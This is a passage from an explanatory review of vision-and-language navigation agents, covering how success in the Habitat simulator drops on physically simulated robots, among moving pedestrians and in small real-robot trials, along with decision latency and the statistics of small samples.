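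The table lists "None known" rather than "None" because the models may have learned from navigation data, possibly including this test. R2R's routes and instructions have been public for years, and the companies don't disclose their training data, so neither Zhou and colleagues nor Dai, Sun and colleagues could rule this out. Testing the models in newly scanned buildings with unpublished instructions would settle the question better than any further run on R2R-CE.

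Running the full test would at least remove the uncertainty from the small sample, and it is no longer too expensive. The median two-tool run took 3.8 minutes and cost $0.70 with Opus 5. With Opus 5.5, it took 66 seconds and 25 model calls, and cost $0.14. At that rate, all 1,839 runs would cost about $260 and take 34 hours if run one after another, or somewhat more, because the median doesn't reflect the extra time and money used by long failed searches. The fixed procedure around GPT-6 Astra was much slower. It made a median of about 205 calls per run and spent an average of 27 minutes waiting for answers.

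## Testing on robots and among people

Every score in the last table comes from Habitat, a simulator in which the agent's body is a cylinder that can't slip or fall over. Its camera never shakes, and nobody else is in the building. The simulator also pauses while the model computes its next action, so an agent that takes 30 seconds per decision instead of half a second doesn't lower its score.

An agent that keeps hitting obstacles can still score well, because many tests let it slide along whatever it hits. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) ran five agents with sliding and with blocking, where a step into an obstacle doesn't move the agent forward. With blocking, adding a simple collision guard raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding, the guard left the success rate unchanged but raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

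*Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes changes to DualVLN that lowered one of its collision measures by 21.3 points. The success rate barely reflected this improvement, rising by only 2.1 points (95% interval −0.1 to 4.2).

### A body that can fall

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built VLN-PE to measure how agents trained in Habitat perform when they control robots in a physics simulator. They moved the 90 Matterport3D buildings into the simulator, and volunteers helped fill holes in the reconstructed floors so that the robots' legs wouldn't fall through. The robots include humanoids, a four-legged robot and a wheeled one. On the legged robots, a learned walking controller turns the agent's commands into steps.

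The controller couldn't climb stairs reliably, so the researchers removed every route with stairs, which left 1,347 of the 1,839 runs in unseen buildings. They counted the robot as fallen if it tipped more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or if its body dropped too close to its feet. They counted it as stuck if it moved less than 0.2 metres and turned less than 15 degrees in 50 steps.

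The main test used the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot. The table also includes results that Wei and colleagues later published for DualVLN. None of these versions had trained in VLN-PE. With instant movement, the simulator places the robot at its next position instead of making it walk there.

| Agent | Success in Habitat | VLN-PE, instant movement | VLN-PE, walking | Runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
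| Seq2Seq | 25.0% | not listed | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| CMA | 32.0% | 21.7% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| NaVid | 37.4% | not listed | 22.4% | 8.6% |
| DualVLN | 64.3% | 63.6% | 51.6% | 12.3% |

Wang, Xia and colleagues summarise the loss as a 34% relative drop, but the drop calculated from the first three rows is 40–50%. The real loss may be larger, because the Habitat scores include routes with stairs, where earlier agents did much worse than on level routes. DualVLN lost about 20% of its success rate.

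The two agents with results for instant movement lost their points at different stages. CMA, the design behind Krantz and colleagues' 32% result, lost about 10 points before it had to walk, probably because the rendering, lighting and camera height were different. DualVLN lost less than a point at that stage, then 12 points when the robot had to walk.

Falls can explain most of those 12 points. If a fall always ends a run, and falls are as common in runs that would have succeeded as in the others, they lower DualVLN's success rate by about 12.3% of 63.6, or 8 points. The robot also got stuck in 2.2% of runs, which adds another 1.4 points. Camera shake and inexact steps could account for the rest.

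DualVLN fell in more runs than NaVid, but it also walked further, averaging 10.1 metres compared with 7.1. Both fell about 1.2 times per 100 metres, compared with 2.3 times for CMA. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) extends this kind of test to four humanoids and ends a run at the first fall.

### Fitting the agent to its robot

Wang, Xia and colleagues also trained CMA from scratch on VLN-PE data, with and without the walking controller. The agent trained on smooth movement succeeded in 21.3% of runs when it moved smoothly and 13.5% when it had to walk. Training on walking data raised the success rate for walking to 18.8% and cut falls from 25.7% to 18.6% of runs. An agent can therefore learn to cope with some of the shaking and misplaced steps.

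Camera height has a large effect too. The Habitat-trained CMA succeeded in 4.7% of runs on the four-legged robot, whose camera is about half a metre above the floor. At that height, a sofa can hide the doors behind it. Training on images from that robot raised success to 17.0%. A version trained on the Habitat data and data from all three kinds of robot reached 23.8% on the four-legged robot and 26.9% on the humanoid, though it also had more training data in total.

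In dim light, NaVid's success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, while that of the CMA model trained in VLN-PE fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%. Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute CMA's smaller drop to its depth sensor. That is plausible, but CMA had also trained on this simulator's images and NaVid hadn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of depth.

A release by NVIDIA (2026) on 3 December also addresses the problem of changing robot bodies. Alpamayo 2 Edge for robotics is a 2-billion-parameter model built on one of the company's driving models. It uses camera images and an instruction to predict waypoints, each with a position and heading, for a separate controller to follow. NVIDIA reports that it was the smallest model compared but had the highest success rate on room-to-room, room-across-room and object-search tests.

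NVIDIA supplies a training recipe for adapting the model to a new robot, because camera viewpoints and possible movements differ between robots. Its humanoid example uses demonstrations by a Unitree G1 in Matterport3D buildings. After this training, the model reached more of its goals in closed-loop simulation, where each movement determines what the camera shows next.

### People on the route

Wei and colleagues made Social-VLN by adding moving human figures to R2R-CE. They placed the figures along the correct route so that the robot would have to deal with them, and checked that none blocked the way completely.

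| Agent | Success without people | Success with people | Human collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 56.9% | 31.4% | 36.4 |
| DualVLN | 64.3% | 37.2% | 35.4 |

Wei and colleagues give no formula for the rate in the last column. They say only that it measures failures caused by unsafe interactions with pedestrians, so it may not be the percentage of runs in which the robot hit someone. Other tests have clearer definitions. For example, according to *DyGeoVLN* (2026), one of the collision rates in the HA-VLN benchmark is the share of runs with at least one collision.

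DualVLN's scores are consistent with a rule that a run fails if the agent hits a person. If 35.4% of its runs failed that way, its overall success rate of 37.2% means it succeeded in 58% of the rest. That is not far below its success rate in tests without people, so collisions would explain most of the 27-point loss.

*DPed-VLN* (2026) separates the effect of people's presence from that of their movement. When people stood still, NaVILA had a human collision rate of 2.1 and succeeded in 23.0% of runs. When the same people moved, the collision rate rose to 40.2, but NaVILA still succeeded in 21.6% of runs. Apparently a robot can hit someone in this test and still succeed, so the success rate is a poor measure of safety.

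DualVLN's fast motion module should help it avoid people, yet its collision rate in Social-VLN is only 1 point lower than StreamVLN's. Computing time may not be the cause, because existing tests with moving people still freeze the scene while the model computes, as Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*. On a real robot, delay would add to whatever problems caused these collisions.

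### Two clocks

At about 2 decisions and 30 motion updates a second, DualVLN uses each goal for roughly 15 updates. On real robots, producing a goal took 0.7 seconds, down from 1.1 after Wei and colleagues made the model reuse earlier computations. (That is nearer 1.4 decisions a second than 2.)

A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 metres

during one decision. If the model starts the next decision at once, the robot will have moved 0.70 metres from where it took the original image by the time a new goal arrives. A person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second makes the delay more serious, because the two come 1.33 metres closer in 0.7 seconds.

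Turning can do more harm than moving forward. Suppose the goal is 3 metres away and the robot turns 20 degrees while the model is deciding. If the motion module applied the goal's old direction to the new heading, it would aim about a metre to one side of the goal.

DualVLN's comparison of old and new images, which corrects for such movement, has four steps:

1. It takes the last image the high-level model used and the current one, and an image encoder turns both into features.
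2. A network layer relates the features of the two images to each other.
3. Another layer compresses the result into 32 tokens.
4. The module uses these tokens and the latent goal to generate a new path.

If the sofa looks larger in the new image and has shifted to the right, the robot has moved towards it, and less of the path remains. The module never receives the distance as a number, so it must learn from its training routes how a change in the view corresponds to a movement.

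GroundingVLN stores its goal as a position on a map, so it doesn't need this comparison, but it makes decisions much more slowly. Li and colleagues measured 37.4 seconds of inference per run, or about 4 seconds for each call to the high-level model. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 2 metres during one call, so it has to either stand still while it decides or act on an old view.

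Hu and colleagues' agent, SPARK-VLN, reduces the wait by starting to plan before the VLM finishes writing a command such as "move forward 75 cm". It passes the VLM's internal features, which already contain hints about direction, to a fast planner. The planner combines them with the current colour and depth images, and revises its path as more features arrive.

This cut the time per update from 0.788 to 0.185 seconds, so a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 9 centimetres per update instead of 39. Success was 10 points higher than when the planner waited for the complete answer. The guidance arrives sooner but is still based on the image the high-level model started with, so it doesn't reflect anything that has happened since.

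Hu and colleagues tested navigation agents first with the simulator paused during inference and then with people continuing to walk during inference. Every agent, including SPARK-VLN, did worse without the pause.

### Trials on real robots

Wei and colleagues tried DualVLN on a wheeled, a four-legged and a humanoid robot, with the model running on a remote server. To measure DualVLN against other agents, they gave each agent 20 trials in a hallway, 20 in a bedroom, and 20 in an office where the route led from room to room. They report high success and low navigation error for DualVLN in all three settings. NaVILA could follow long routes but often missed the final goal in the office. StreamVLN avoided some obstacles but then failed to complete the task.

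Li and colleagues tested GroundingVLN on a wheeled robot, with 10 runs at each of three difficulty levels. It beat three other agents at every level, most clearly on medium and hard routes. Both teams published their success rates only as charts.

Samples this small can reveal only large differences. The table shows what this means if an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs. The last column uses Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, at the usual 5% level.

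| Runs per agent | 95% interval for the agent | Rival's successes for a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 2 or fewer |
| 20 | 58–92% | 9 or fewer |

With 10 runs each, even a difference of eight successes to three could be due to chance. GroundingVLN's lead at all three levels is stronger evidence than a lead at any one level. If four agents were equally good and never tied, a given agent would have a 1 in 64 chance of leading at all three. But the trials covered only routes and buildings that the researchers chose.

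Wang, Xia and colleagues' robot trial had just 14 runs. CMA succeeded in four runs after training in VLN-PE and in one without it, a difference too small to rely on. It came near the goal in eight runs with the training and two without, which is somewhat better evidence that the training helped.

In a broader trial for their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compared existing kinds of agent in ten real scenes. An agent that used only colour images and chose its movements directly fell from 61% success in simulation to 22% on the robot. An agent with separate high-level and motion parts succeeded in 51% of the real runs. This favours the divided design, although the two agents also differed in other ways. The researchers also found that success depended heavily on the type of instruction, and that the agents weren't good enough at avoiding obstacles.

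Zhou and colleagues tested their general-purpose agent on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in 31 exploratory runs at two indoor sites. They designed the tasks by hand and warn against treating the totals as a success rate, but the differences between task types are still informative. The agent completed all four conditional tasks and all four reporting tasks, but only three of six multi-stage tasks. It completed three of six doorway tasks, failed two, and had to stop the remaining one because of a hardware problem.

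The agent was often right about what it saw and what to do next over a short distance. It had more trouble judging how much space its body needed, remembering where things were once they were out of view, and, as in simulation, checking that a movement had happened.
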